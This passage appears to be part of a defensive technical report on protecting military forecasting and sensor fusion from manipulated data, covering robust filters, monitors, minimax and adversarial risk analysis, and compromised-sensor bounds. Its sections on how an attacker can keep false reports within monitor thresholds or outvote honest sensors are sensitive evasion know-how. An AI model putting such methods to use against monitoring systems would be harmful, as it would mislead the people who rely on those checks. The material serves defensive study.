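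A shift of 0.01 standard deviations makes no difference to most individual decisions, but it can matter when errors accumulate, for instance in a long-run average. The small shifts add up to 56 standard deviations before detection, and the large ones to 18. Using small shifts triples the opponent's total effect, but the attack takes 300 times as long.

### Limiting the pull of one report

A bad report may move the estimate before a monitor raises an alarm. In a Kalman filter, one bad report can move the estimate any distance, because the filter corrects by the same fraction of the difference between the report and its prediction, however large that difference is. If the fraction is one half, and the filter predicts 100 km while the radar reports 120 km, the new estimate is 110 km.

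The normal error model produces this compromise, which fits neither the prediction nor the report. A normal distribution makes large errors so improbable that a single error of 20 standard deviations is about e^100 times less likely than two errors of 10. The calculation therefore assigns half the discrepancy to the prediction and half to the radar. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, gives large errors a small but realistic probability. One very bad radar report then becomes a more likely explanation than two smaller errors, and the estimate stays near the prediction.

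Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, get a similar result by giving less weight to reports with large prediction errors:

weight = 1 / (1 + error² / c²)

The filter divides the radar's variance by this weight, as though a surprising report came from a worse radar. The constant c determines how quickly the weight falls. With c = 2 km, the report of 120 km gets a weight of 1/101. The radar's variance rises from 1 to 101, the gain drops from 0.5 to 1/102, and the estimate moves by only 0.2 km. Other reports give these results:

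| Radar report | Kalman filter | Down-weighted filter |
|---|---|---|
| 102 km | 101.0 km | 100.7 km |
| 103 km | 101.5 km | 100.7 km |
| 105 km | 102.5 km | 100.6 km |
| 120 km | 110.0 km | 100.2 km |
| 200 km | 150.0 km | 100.0 km |

In this update, no report can move the down-weighted estimate by more than 0.71 km. The most effective false report is about 2.8 km from the prediction, or two standard deviations of the normal prediction error, which is well within the range of genuine reports. After the report of 120 km, the ordinary filter gives its estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 km, the same as after a good report. The down-weighted filter leaves the standard deviation at about 1 km because it has used almost none of the new information.

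The protection also gives genuine reports less weight, so the estimate follows a real manoeuvre more slowly and can be slow to recover from deception. If an opponent has already moved the estimate 20 km away from the aircraft, the filter treats the first genuine report as an outlier and corrects only 0.2 km of the error, where the ordinary filter would correct 10 km. Later reports count for more as the filter's uncertainty grows.

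Duran-Martin and colleagues proved that one bad report can change an ordinary Kalman filter's posterior without limit, but that the effect is bounded in their filter, which gives suspicious reports less weight. They then simulated an object moving in two dimensions, in 500 trials of 1,000 steps. The measurements had either heavy-tailed errors or a 5% chance of coming from doubled coordinates. Their filter tracked the object better than the ordinary one in both tests and took no longer to run. Two older robust filters took between 1.2 and 5.3 times as long, and neither tracked the object well when the errors were heavy-tailed. A variant that ignored suspicious reports altogether usually did well, but it sometimes made very large errors in the test with doubled coordinates.

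The outliers in those simulations were random. In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) let an opponent choose the false values, as long as chance decides which reports the opponent controls and the expected share is below half. Their algorithm provably comes close to the performance of a Kalman filter that uses only the uncorrupted reports. They also showed that such guarantees are impossible if the opponent chooses when to corrupt reports. This is a serious limitation for air defence, because old reports are of little use in locating an aircraft now. An opponent who can falsify only 1% of 1,000 reports can still control all the recent data by choosing the last 10.

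### Outliers that create false states

The model in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (ICML 2026) adds a new hidden state when the data fit none of the existing ones. This is useful when an opponent adopts a new pattern of activity, but a single outlying report can also make the model add a state that matches no real pattern.

Down-weighting does not prevent this. The paper proves that the more extreme the report, the more strongly the calculation favours a new state, whose parameters are still vague enough to fit almost anything. Heavy-tailed errors did not solve the problem either. The remedy is to collect reports in batches, weigh each batch as a whole, and allow a change of state only between batches.

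One test used 2,500 simulated observations from three states, with 1% of the observations replaced by random values between −600 and 600. The other measurements in this table come from hourly electricity demand between 2017 and 2020:

| Method | Forecast error, simulated data | Forecast error, electricity | State changes detected, simulated data | Detection delay, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
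| No protection | 101.7 | 0.57 | 36% | 0.2 steps |
| Down-weighting only | 103.8 | 0.63 | 34% | 0 steps |
| Down-weighting and batches | 46.1 | 0.47 | 99.6% | 3.4 steps |

On the simulated data, the first two methods created more than 30 false states. The full method found the correct three states and cut the forecast error by 55% compared with no protection. (The abstract gives a reduction of up to 67%, but the largest in the main results is 63%, against a different kind of model.) Its error was still far higher than the 2.9 achieved by a method that used the whole series at once. On the electricity data, the full method detected the change in demand in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, while the other two mostly stayed in one state.

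Batches are a poor choice when states change quickly. In the test on orders for Microsoft shares, tuning selected a batch of one report, which removes the extra protection, and the methods performed almost equally. Delay is the main drawback for a centre. In the hourly patrol example, a delay of 3.4 steps would be more than three hours, by which time the raid might be over. The outliers in these tests were also accidental. An opponent who sent consistent false reports for a whole batch would supply the evidence the method needs to infer a change of state.

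### Plausible lies and the time they take

Monitors and robust filters respond to implausible data, so they do little against a careful opponent, who sends plausible data. In the patrol example, a monitor that treated a low report after two high ones as suspicious would raise an alarm about a third of the time that two high reports arrived. A robust filter would have no extreme value to discount, because the sensors can report only "high" or "low". Yet one false low report can be enough to keep the patrol on the ground. Blocking large changes to a forecast also helps little when the decision margin is narrow, as in the radon example.

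These defences are useful because they slow deception, which can matter a great deal in air defence. If the system uses an ordinary Kalman filter and no monitor, an opponent can move the radar track by 20 km with one report that is 40 km off. With the down-weighted filter, an opponent who keeps each report 3 km ahead of the prediction needs about 22 reports to move the track that far, which takes nearly four minutes at one report every ten seconds.

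A monitor that adds up signed prediction errors slows the attack further. Moving an ordinary Kalman filter's estimate by 20 km requires prediction errors that total 40 km, however the opponent spreads them. The total stays within three standard deviations of normal only if the attack lasts at least 89 reports, or about 15 minutes. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 225 km in that time. The opponent would have to start early, keep control of the radar reports throughout and stay close to the filter's predictions, and could fail at any of these.

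Fifteen minutes does not hinder an opponent who spends months staging routine flights. Monitors and robust filters are therefore likely to protect a live track better than they protect the long-term record of normal activity. Training a forecaster against worst-case changes could add protection, but it requires assumptions about what the opponent can alter.

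## Defences that plan for an opponent

A defender can build assumptions about an opponent into a model in two ways. In worst-case, or minimax, design, the defender looks for the rule that does best against the most damaging attack the opponent could make. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to what the opponent will do and looks for the rule with the best average result. None of the tests below used military data, though one simulated a military surveillance mission.

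### The patrol rule under attack

Suppose an opponent planning a raid can see all three sensor reports and change one high report to low. The centre launches the patrol on two or more high reports, which is the best rule for unaltered data. Under attack, the patrol takes off only if all three sensors detect the raid, because otherwise fewer than two high reports remain. The share of raids missed rises from 10.4% to 48.8%.

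If the centre launches on a single high report instead, it misses only 10.4% of raids under attack. It pays for this in quiet periods, when false launches rise from 10.4% to 48.8%. With a loss of 1 for each launch and 10 for each missed raid, the expected cost of the new rule under attack is

0.2 × (0.104 × 10 + 0.896 × 1) + 0.8 × 0.488 × 1 = 0.778

The same calculation gives the cost of the other rules:

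| The patrol takes off on | Expected cost without tampering | Expected cost if the opponent tampers in every raid |
|---|---|---|
| three high reports | 1.085 | 2.006 |
| two or more | 0.470 | 1.162 |
| one or more | 0.605 | 0.778 |
| any reports at all | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Minimax design solves

minimise over rules ( maximise over attacks ( expected cost ) )

It therefore takes the larger loss in each row and picks the row where it is smallest, which here means launching on one high report. If nobody tampers with the reports, the centre's loss is 0.605 instead of 0.470, or 29% higher. This difference is the price of robustness, the ordinary performance given up for protection against an attack.

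The minimax choice is the same whether the chance of tampering is 90% or one in a thousand. It can therefore be used when nobody can estimate that chance, but it is wasteful when tampering is rare.

### Forecasters trained against hidden attacks

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, apply minimax design to a neural network called Spacetime, which forecasts a series by carrying a summary of its past from one step to the next, much as a Kalman filter does. They look for the forecaster f that solves

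minimise over f ( maximise over hidden attacks a ( average of (f(data + a) − true future)² ) )

An attack of any size counts as hidden if it doesn't make the monitor raise more alarms than usual. The problem is a Stackelberg game in which the defender first commits to a forecaster, and an attacker who knows both the forecaster and the monitor then picks the best attack.

Anand and Pappas approximate the solution by adversarial training. They train the forecaster on clean data, then search for attacks by changing the inputs in small steps, each in the direction that increases the forecast error fastest. The search stops just before the monitor would raise an alarm. They then continue training the forecaster on the altered inputs, paired with the true outcomes.

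Their main test forecasts one customer's hourly electricity use 12 hours ahead. The extra training did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The average error on clean data fell from 48.2 to about 46.3, which they attribute to less overfitting. They compared two monitors with a plain cap on the size of the attack:

| What limits the attacker | Size of the attack | Forecast error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
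|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network that checks whether the data look normal | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| A test on the size of the forecast error | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| A cap on the attack's size | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas judge by the last column and conclude that the neural-network monitor produced the most robust forecaster, about 10% better than the cap. The third column matters more for an air operations centre, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The neural-network monitor let through the largest attack and the greatest damage, even though it raised four or five false alarms a month, compared with two or three a year for the simpler test.

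The electricity results include no attacked error for the original forecaster, so they can't show how much the training helped. Three other datasets can:

| Dataset | Clean error, before and after training | Attacked error, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121, 0.0127 | 0.0692, 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6, 7.4 | 12.1, 10.1 |
| U.S. births | 379, 366 | 380, 367 |

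Only the traffic data show the expected trade-off, in which the training reduced error under attack by about 5% but increased error without an attack by about 6%. In the other two cases, the forecaster became more accurate in general. On river flow, the attack added 1.4 to the error before the training and 2.7 after it. The evidence that the training protects specifically against attacks is therefore weak.

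The "worst case" in such training is also only the worst attack that the search finds. Anand and Pappas built another attack that needs no access to the forecaster and rescales the recent data by as much as the monitor allows. Against the original forecasters on the same three datasets, it caused 1.4 to 3.8 times as much error as the step-by-step search. The attacker does have to know the values being forecast, which few people would for next week's river flow but an opponent would for its own raids.

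For a linear forecaster, the worst-case effect of an attack can be calculated directly, without a search. If a matrix H lists the effect of each input on each forecast, the largest change that an attack of size 1 can cause is H's largest singular value. For the three-day forecast of the two-weight model of flying near a border, this value is 0.92. Anand and Pappas use this result to show that if a model's internal dynamics are unstable, the worst case can grow exponentially with the length of the data window or the forecast horizon. Engineers can check for this instability before they put a model into service.

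### A worst case that shrinks with evidence

A defender that plans for a fixed worst case stays equally cautious throughout a mission. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) presents a method that reduces this caution as evidence accumulates. In the paper's simulations, an uncrewed aircraft moves among surveillance locations and chooses a sensing mode at each. The threat at each location is one of a few types, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that transmits intermittently, but the aircraft doesn't know which. Each type implies different probabilities for what the aircraft will observe and whether the threat will detect it.

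The planner chooses actions by solving

value(state) = max over actions ( min over plausible threats ( reward + γ × expected value of the next state ) )

where γ, here 0.98, makes later rewards count slightly less. At first every type of threat is plausible everywhere. After each observation the planner updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops any type that has become very improbable. Once one type is probable enough, the planner drops all the others and plans for that type alone.

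Choi and Li compared this planner with one that always assumes the most probable threat and one that never drops any. Each flew 100 missions of 2,000 steps over 12 locations with three types of threat:

| Planner | Information gathered | Times detected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable threat | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed worst case | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Shrinking worst case | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |

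The shrinking worst-case planner gathered 13% less information than the most optimistic planner, and the threats detected it about one-sixth as often. The fixed worst-case planner was a poor choice even for safety, because it always used the mode that was safest against an unknown threat, whereas a planner that has identified the threat can choose a safer one. It also took longer to compute, at 47 milliseconds a step against 32, because it kept considering every type of threat.

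The advantage was smaller in a second experiment with less regular observations, where the three planners were detected 109, 88 and 77 times. The total rewards also depend on how heavily the researchers chose to penalise detection.

The simulated threats make no decisions, although the mission is called adversarial. Each behaves according to its type throughout, and the correct type is on the planner's list from the start. The list can only shrink, and Choi and Li acknowledge that the policy may be biased if it shrinks to the wrong threat. An opponent could try to cause this by operating a dangerous radar as if it were a harmless one until the planner removed the correct type from the list.

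The patrol has the same weakness. Suppose the centre starts by considering both honest sensors and tampering, then rules out tampering after months of normal reports. It would go back to launching on two high reports, as the opponent hoped. Those months are no evidence about an opponent who tampers only during raids. Keeping a small minimum probability on every threat would prevent this error, but the centre would always be somewhat more cautious.

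### Putting probabilities on the opponent's choices

Minimax design assumes that the opponent does whatever harms the defender most. Real opponents have their own aims and may lose something by tampering. Game theory accounts for this by seeking an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. To calculate one, the analyst usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

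*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) calls it optimistic to assume that you know how your adversary values outcomes. In war, both sides spend heavily to keep this information secret. Bayesian games relax the assumption by allowing several types of opponent, but they normally require both sides to start from the same probabilities for those types, which *Insider threat modeling* (2019) considers unrealistic. Conventional risk analysis doesn't require the two sides to share any knowledge, but it treats an attack as an event that occurs with some frequency, like a storm, and so leaves out the opponent's reasoning.

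The patrol decision is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. The opponent may gain nothing from a wasted sortie, and might lose access to the sensors by tampering with them. This weakens an argument for minimax design that is convincing in zero-sum games, that designers need to know only what the opponent can do, not what the opponent is thinking.

Adversarial risk analysis takes the side of one party only. The defender models the opponent's decision, admits to being unsure about its ingredients, and works out a probability for each possible attack. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) lists applications in defence, counterterrorism and the protection of ships from pirates. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, which the journal *Statistical Science* published in 2024, developed the method for software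 that sorts objects into classes. For the patrol, it has four steps:

1. **Write down the opponent's choice.** The opponent gains G if the patrol stays on the ground and pays c to change a report. If the opponent expects the centre to launch on two high reports, tampering raises the chance of success from 0.104 to 0.488. The opponent therefore tampers if 0.384 × G is greater than c.
2. **Put probabilities on the unknowns.** Suppose the centre considers every value of c/G between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of tampering in a raid, q, is then 0.384. In larger problems, software draws many possible sets of utilities and beliefs for the opponent, finds the best attack for each set, and counts how often each attack comes up.
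3. **Correct the probability of the reports.** P(reports | raid) = (1 − q) × P(reports | raid, no tampering) + q × P(reports | raid, tampering). For one high report, this is 0.616 × 0.096 + 0.384 × 0.384 = 0.207, compared with 0.096 for honest sensors.
4. **Apply Bayes' rule as before,** and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The corrected probabilities of a raid are as follows:

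| High reports received | No tampering (q = 0) | Uncertain opponent (q = 0.384) | Certain tampering (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The threshold for launching is still 0.1, so in the middle column the patrol takes off on one high report. The probability of a raid after one high report reaches 0.1 when q is about 26%. Comparing costs gives the same break-even point. Launching on one report lowers the cost by about 0.38 per period if the opponent tampers in raids and raises it by about 0.13 if not, so it lowers the average cost when q exceeds 0.13/(0.13 + 0.38). Officers therefore only have to agree on whether q is above or below about a quarter.

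The zero in the last column shows the danger of being certain about what an opponent will do. If the opponent always changes one high report during a raid, three high reports can never come from a raid, so the model would keep the patrol on the ground even when every sensor reported high activity. This happens only if the centre sets q above 99.3%, so a small doubt is enough to prevent it.

Gallego and colleagues tested the method on malicious software. Their classifier used 76 yes-or-no features to label a program as a trojan, adware, a virus or harmless, and it was right 68% of the time. When an attacker could change one feature of each malicious program, accuracy fell to 52%. The corrected classifier raised it to 66%.

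To make this correction, the software draws programs from the clean data, simulates what the attacker would do to each, and keeps those whose altered versions are close enough to the program under examination. It then averages the classifier's predictions over the programs it kept. A simpler version, which treated every program one change away as an equally likely original, did no better than the unprotected classifier, so the gain came from modelling the attacker's aims. However, the test favoured the defence because the defender's probabilities were centred on the attacker's true values.

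### Correcting the input or training the model

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, give a more general version that covers both classification and numerical prediction. They describe an attack as a channel, P(x′ | x, θ), the probability that the model receives x′ given the true input x and model parameters θ. Ordinary adversarial training is a limiting case in which the channel puts all its probability on one attack and the parameters have a single value.

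A reactive defence leaves the trained model alone and averages its predictions over the possible true inputs:

P(outcome | x′) = Σ P(outcome | x) × P(x | x′)

The corrected patrol decision works this way. A proactive defence instead uses the channel during training, so the model learns from inputs that contain simulated attacks. Once trained, the model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Arce and colleagues tested both on pictures of handwritten digits. The last column below converts their measure of predictive quality into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct digit in clean pictures:

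| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, strong attack | Probability given to the correct digit, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.89 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 0.06 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Training on attacks from a second neural network | 96% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Reactive correction | 89% | 81% | 0.03 |

The reactive correction was the most accurate under attack, but it lost seven percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures, and its probabilities were very poor. It usually chose the right digit, but it must sometimes have given the right digit almost no chance. The patrol decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.1, so a centre would probably do better with the mixture of attacks, which lost almost no accuracy on clean data.

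Ordinary adversarial training did badly here partly because it used single-step attacks, while the test attack took 50 steps. Adding random noise to the same single-step attacks raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 67%, so representing uncertainty about the attacker seems to help. The balance of the training data also mattered, as the version trained on the second network's attacks without any clean pictures recognised only 59% of clean digits.

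The numerical tests gave similar results. In the wine quality test, the strong attack raised an unprotected model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. Training on a mixture of attacks kept the error under attack to 1.1 and, at least in this test, barely changed the error on clean data, which was 0.74.

### If the opponent model is wrong

A defence that relies on a model of the opponent can fail if the model is wrong. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, studied this with a spam filter and 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. A spammer could add one word to each message. The filter estimated how likely the spammer thought each message was to be caught, and the researchers then made the simulated spammer depart from that estimate.

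A game-theoretic filter that assumed one fixed value did about as well as adversarial risk analysis when the departures were small, but worse when they were large. Adversarial risk analysis stayed above 87% accuracy throughout. A filter that allowed for too wide a range of spammers did somewhat worse against a predictable spammer.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns an error in one number. The spammer still added at most one word, which is the behaviour the filter was designed for. Errors of that size also do little damage in the patrol example. If the opponent controls one fixed sensor instead of choosing which report to change, the break-even point moves from 26% to 33%. A centre that wrongly used 26% when q was 30% would lose only about 0.013 per period.

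An opponent who instead adds a false high report in every quiet period, to wear out the crews, does more harm. A centre that launches on one report would then launch every time, while one that waits for two would launch in 48.8% of quiet periods. The rule that protects against suppressed reports would have an expected loss of 1.014, compared with 0.778 for the old rule. Gallego and colleagues cover only attackers who disguise something harmful as harmless, and leave attacks that cause false alarms to later work.

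*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the best choice changes. This can show which assumptions matter, but it can't supply a plan that nobody thought of.

### Mutual anticipation

The figure of 0.384 for q applies when the opponent expects the centre to wait for two high reports. An opponent who expects it to launch after one has less reason to tamper, because tampering then raises the chance of success only from 0.008 to 0.104. By the same calculation, q falls to 0.096. That is below the break-even point, so the centre should go back to waiting for two reports, which makes tampering attractive again.

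In game theory, a random rule ends this cycle. If the centre launches on a single high report 43% of the time, q settles at the break-even point and neither side gains by changing. But this works only if the opponent knows the 43% rate and the centre has the right probabilities for c/G. Adversarial risk analysis was developed to avoid these assumptions.

Naveiro and colleagues suggest that the defender model how each side anticipates the other for as many steps as the available information supports, then use deliberately vague probabilities for the rest. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses level-k thinking for repeated decisions. A level-1 player chooses the best response to an opponent who doesn't anticipate, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

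In the patrol example, the centre could put a probability r on the opponent expecting it to launch on one report. Then

q = 0.384 × (1 − r) + 0.096 × r

and launching on one report is the better choice as long as r is below 43%. Stopping there is somewhat arbitrary, since r also depends on what the opponent thinks the centre will do. It does at least leave intelligence staff with a question they can discuss: has the opponent noticed the new rule?

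### Opponents who adapt

An opponent can find this out by watching when the patrol takes off. The centre should then change r, and with it the decision, but it gets few chances to learn because raids are rare. Gallego Alcalá extends the standard model of sequential decisions to include an adversary whose behaviour the agent learns as it goes, and reports better results in simulations than when the agent ignores the adversary. The simulated agents could practise many times, which a centre can't do with real raids.

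Worst-case (minimax) design has the advantage of limiting the defender's loss however much the opponent learns. If the opponent can only suppress one report, the loss from launching on a single high report is at most 0.778 per period. Adversarial risk analysis gives no such limit, because its result is an average over the defender's own beliefs. A centre could reasonably calculate both, and prefer the minimax rule where an opponent has had a long time to watch.

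Training on varied attacks may also give some protection against new ones. The digit classifier that Arce and colleagues trained on a second network's attacks had not been trained on the 50-step attack, but it was still 60% accurate against it, ten times the accuracy of the unprotected classifier.

### The cost of computing

The patrol calculation fits on one page because there are only four possible counts of high reports, but the work grows quickly for the spam filter. If a spammer may add or remove any of the 54 words, a message could have started as any of 2⁵⁴ others, or about 18 million billion. Limiting the spammer to adding one word leaves at most 55 possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues still had to simulate the spammer's decision repeatedly for each one, which at 1,000 simulations each means solving up to 55,000 decisions for a single email.

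They reduce the computation by sampling from the possible originals, stopping once the answer is clear, and running the simulations in parallel. This is still too slow for images, so Gallego and colleagues moved the simulated attacks into training. The reactive defence of Arce and colleagues also needs the whole training dataset for every prediction. An air operations centre might therefore use a reactive correction for the next day's plan, when it has hours to spare, and rely on training for a radar track that changes every few seconds.

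Staff time may be scarcer than computer time, and these defences need staff to specify what each opponent wants, can do and believes, and to keep that information up to date. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* acknowledges that its method gives a more detailed picture of risk but requires more analysis than standard approaches.

### From evasion to poisoning

All of these forecasters and classifiers are designed to resist evasion, not poisoning. Anand and Pappas start from historical data that no one has attacked. Gallego and colleagues, Naveiro and colleagues, and Arce and colleagues also assume clean training data, which they need both to train the model and to simulate what the opponent would do to an unaltered input.

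A model that learns continuously may not have clean data to learn from. If an opponent stages flights for months, for example, the model stops treating high reports as a sign of a raid, so neither a robust filter nor a correction for suppressed reports would help.

In the hourly patrol example, the defence extends easily to poisoning if the opponent decides afresh each hour whether to tamper. The centre could correct the probability of each report for tampering and carry the corrected belief forward to the next hour. But an opponent could instead plan a whole sequence, as the attacker on hidden Markov models does in the work of Caballero and colleagues. The defender would then have to consider every true history that the opponent could have turned into the recorded one. Even a single sensor with two possible reports an hour has nearly 17 million possible histories in a day.

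Most of the methods also leave the decision itself unprotected. Arce and colleagues protect the predictive distribution and name robust decision-making as the next step.

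## When several sensors protect a forecast and when they do not

The defences described so far protect one model that uses one stream of data. An air operations centre has many sensors, so it can also check them against one another. In their review, *Adversarial machine learning and adversarial risk analysis in multi-source command and control*, Caballero, Friend and Blasch (2021) were apparently the first to state the problem for a military command. They pointed out that research on attacks usually deals with a single algorithm, whereas a command with several sources has to notice manipulation across many streams and limit its effects in several algorithms at once. Later tests have used simulated drones, cars and robots, and recordings from one uncrewed boat, but no data from an air operations centre.

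### Adding up evidence

Fusion is easiest to follow with odds, the probability of a raid divided by the probability of none. If the sensors are independent, each report multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds(raid | reports) = log-odds(raid) + Σ log [ P(report i | raid) / P(report i | no raid) ]

In the patrol example, a high report multiplies the odds by 4 and a low report divides them by 4. If each factor of 4 counts as one point, the prior of 0.2 is −1 point. The centre launches the patrol if the total is above −1.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. Two high reports and one low report give a total of 0, or even odds.

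With five sensors, the same rule launches on three or more high reports. An opponent who can change one high report to low succeeds only if the true reports are already close to the threshold, which happens less often with more sensors:

| Sensors | Raids missed, no tampering | One report suppressed | Two reports suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 48.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 26.3% | 67.2% |
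| 7 | 3.3% | 14.8% | 42.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 8.6% | 26.2% |

Going from three sensors to five nearly halves the number of missed raids if the opponent can still suppress only one report. If the opponent can suppress two of the five reports, the centre misses more raids than it would with three sensors and one report suppressed.

These sensors can send only "high" or "low", which limits each to one point either way. A sensor that reports how strong its evidence is can decide the total by itself. Suppose four honest sensors out of five report high, for a total of +3. If the fifth reports evidence of a million to one against a raid, or about −10 points, the total falls to −7 and the probability of a raid to 0.00006. Adding honest sensors doesn't solve this, because the opponent can always send a larger number.

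The simplest remedy is to cap each sensor's contribution. With a cap of 2 points, the false report lowers the total only to +1, so the patrol takes off.

A model that allows for tampering produces a cap without anyone having to choose one. Suppose an honest sensor sends the extreme report in half of all quiet periods but in only one raid out of two million. Suppose also that the sensor has a 1% chance of being compromised, in which case it sends the report half the time whatever is happening. The evidence against a raid is then

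(0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.0000005 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 100

The model counts the report as 100 to one, or −3.3 points, and the patrol still takes off. The drawback is that the model also counts decisive evidence from an uncompromised sensor, such as a camera image of the suspected bombers still parked, as no more than 100 to one.

For a quantity such as an aircraft's range, taking the median of the sensors' reports limits each sensor's influence. Suppose five radars report 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102 km. If an opponent changes one of the 100s to 400, the average jumps from 100.4 to 160.4 km, but the median moves only from 100 to 101 km. If the opponent changes both 100s to 400, the median is 102 km, which is still a genuine reading. A third false report would give the opponent control of the median. In peacetime, however, the median of many sensors with normally distributed errors is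 only as accurate as the average of about 64% as many sensors.

### How many false reports a group can outvote

The limit of two false reports out of five holds for votes as well. Suppose honest sensors never make mistakes, and the centre launches the patrol when at least k of its n sensors report high. To catch a raid despite f suppressed reports, it needs n − f ≥ k. To avoid a false launch despite f invented reports, it needs k ≥ f + 1. Both are possible only if

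n ≥ 2f + 1

With two compromised sensors out of four, the vote can split two against two, and nothing in the reports shows which pair is honest.

This bound is a minimum, and real sensors need a wider margin because even uncompromised ones make mistakes. With three sensors, the centre in the patrol example meets the bound for one false report but still misses 48.8% of raids. A centre that needs to guard only against suppression can launch on a single high report, and then f + 1 error-free sensors are enough.

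When sensors measure different things, their number alone doesn't determine whether they protect a forecast. Engineers call a system observable if the sensor readings over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls a linear system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors. According to *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014), the state can be determined uniquely despite f corrupted sensors if the system is 2f-sparse observable.

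The state of an aircraft approaching in a straight line at constant speed consists of its range and speed. A ranging radar measures the range, and two of its readings also give the speed. A Doppler radar measures only the speed. With three ranging radars, each can determine the state by itself, so the centre can withstand one corrupted sensor.

Suppose a Doppler radar replaces one of the ranging radars. If the two remaining ranging radars put the aircraft at 100 km and 120 km, and both ranges shrink at the same rate, the Doppler reading is consistent with both. The centre can't tell which range is false, and ten more Doppler radars wouldn't help. Removing the two ranging radars leaves the range unknown, so the system is not 2-sparse observable.

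The number is 2f because two explanations of the same data can each treat a different set of f sensors as corrupted. The remaining sensors must therefore read differently in the two states, or both explanations will fit. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives a case with five sensors, two of them corrupted. Sensor 1 would read the same in either of two states, sensors 2 and 3 fit one state, and sensors 4 and 5 fit the other, so the corrupted pair could be either 2 and 3 or 4 and 5.

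No method can therefore guarantee recovery of the true state once an opponent controls half the sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that recover the state with half or more of the sensors corrupted, under added conditions. This is consistent with the limit, which concerns the worst possible set of false readings. If two uncorrupted radars both report 100 km and three corrupted ones report 80, 130 and 155 km, the pair that agrees is probably right. An opponent who understood the method would try to make all three corrupted radars report the same distance, such as 120 km, so that they outnumbered the other two.

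### How often a compromised sensor should lie

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) studies opponents who adapt to the fusion rule. The thesis sets up games between a fusion centre and an opponent who controls some of the centre's sensors. The main civilian application is detecting radio signals. Many of the games have 20 sensors, and the opponent controls 30 to 45% of them.

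In one game, 46% of the sensors are compromised, and the honest ones have the same error rates as in the patrol example. If the compromised sensors always reverse their reports, a report picked at random is correct with probability 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.524. If half the sensors are compromised, this probability falls to 0.5, and the centre learns nothing from a simple vote.

However, a sensor that always lies becomes useful to the centre once the centre identifies it and reverses its reports. A sensor that is wrong 80% of the time is then as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. If a sensor lies half the time, its reports are pure noise, and reversing them doesn't help. The opponent therefore has to weigh immediate damage against the risk that the centre will identify the sensor, and the best frequency of lying depends on the centre's rule. In one set of Kallas's games, each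 side has a single best choice when 6 or 9 of the 20 sensors are compromised. With 8, neither side has one, and both have to choose at random.

The thesis also covers networks without a fusion centre, in which each sensor repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' until they all agree. In such a network, 2 compromised sensors out of 20 are enough to reverse the decision. Suppose the sensors average −2.5 when there is nothing to detect, and the network reports a detection if the final average is above zero. If two sensors each add 27 to their measurements, the average rises by 2 × 27 / 20 = 2.7, to +0.2.

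Kallas's remedy is to censor the data before averaging, which works like a cap. The opponent then adapts to the censoring rule. At equilibrium, the opponent's payoff is 0.018 with 10% of 20 sensors compromised and 0.110 with 20% compromised. With 20% of 50 sensors compromised, the payoff is 0.056, so the larger network is safer even when the opponent controls the same share of sensors.

### Shared points of failure

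More sensors offer little protection if the opponent can corrupt all their reports in one place, such as a shared relay. An opponent who controls the relay can change every report to low and hide every raid. If there is a 10% chance that the opponent controls the relay, the centre misses 15.2% of raids with five sensors and 11.8% with nine, and adding more can't bring the rate below 10%.

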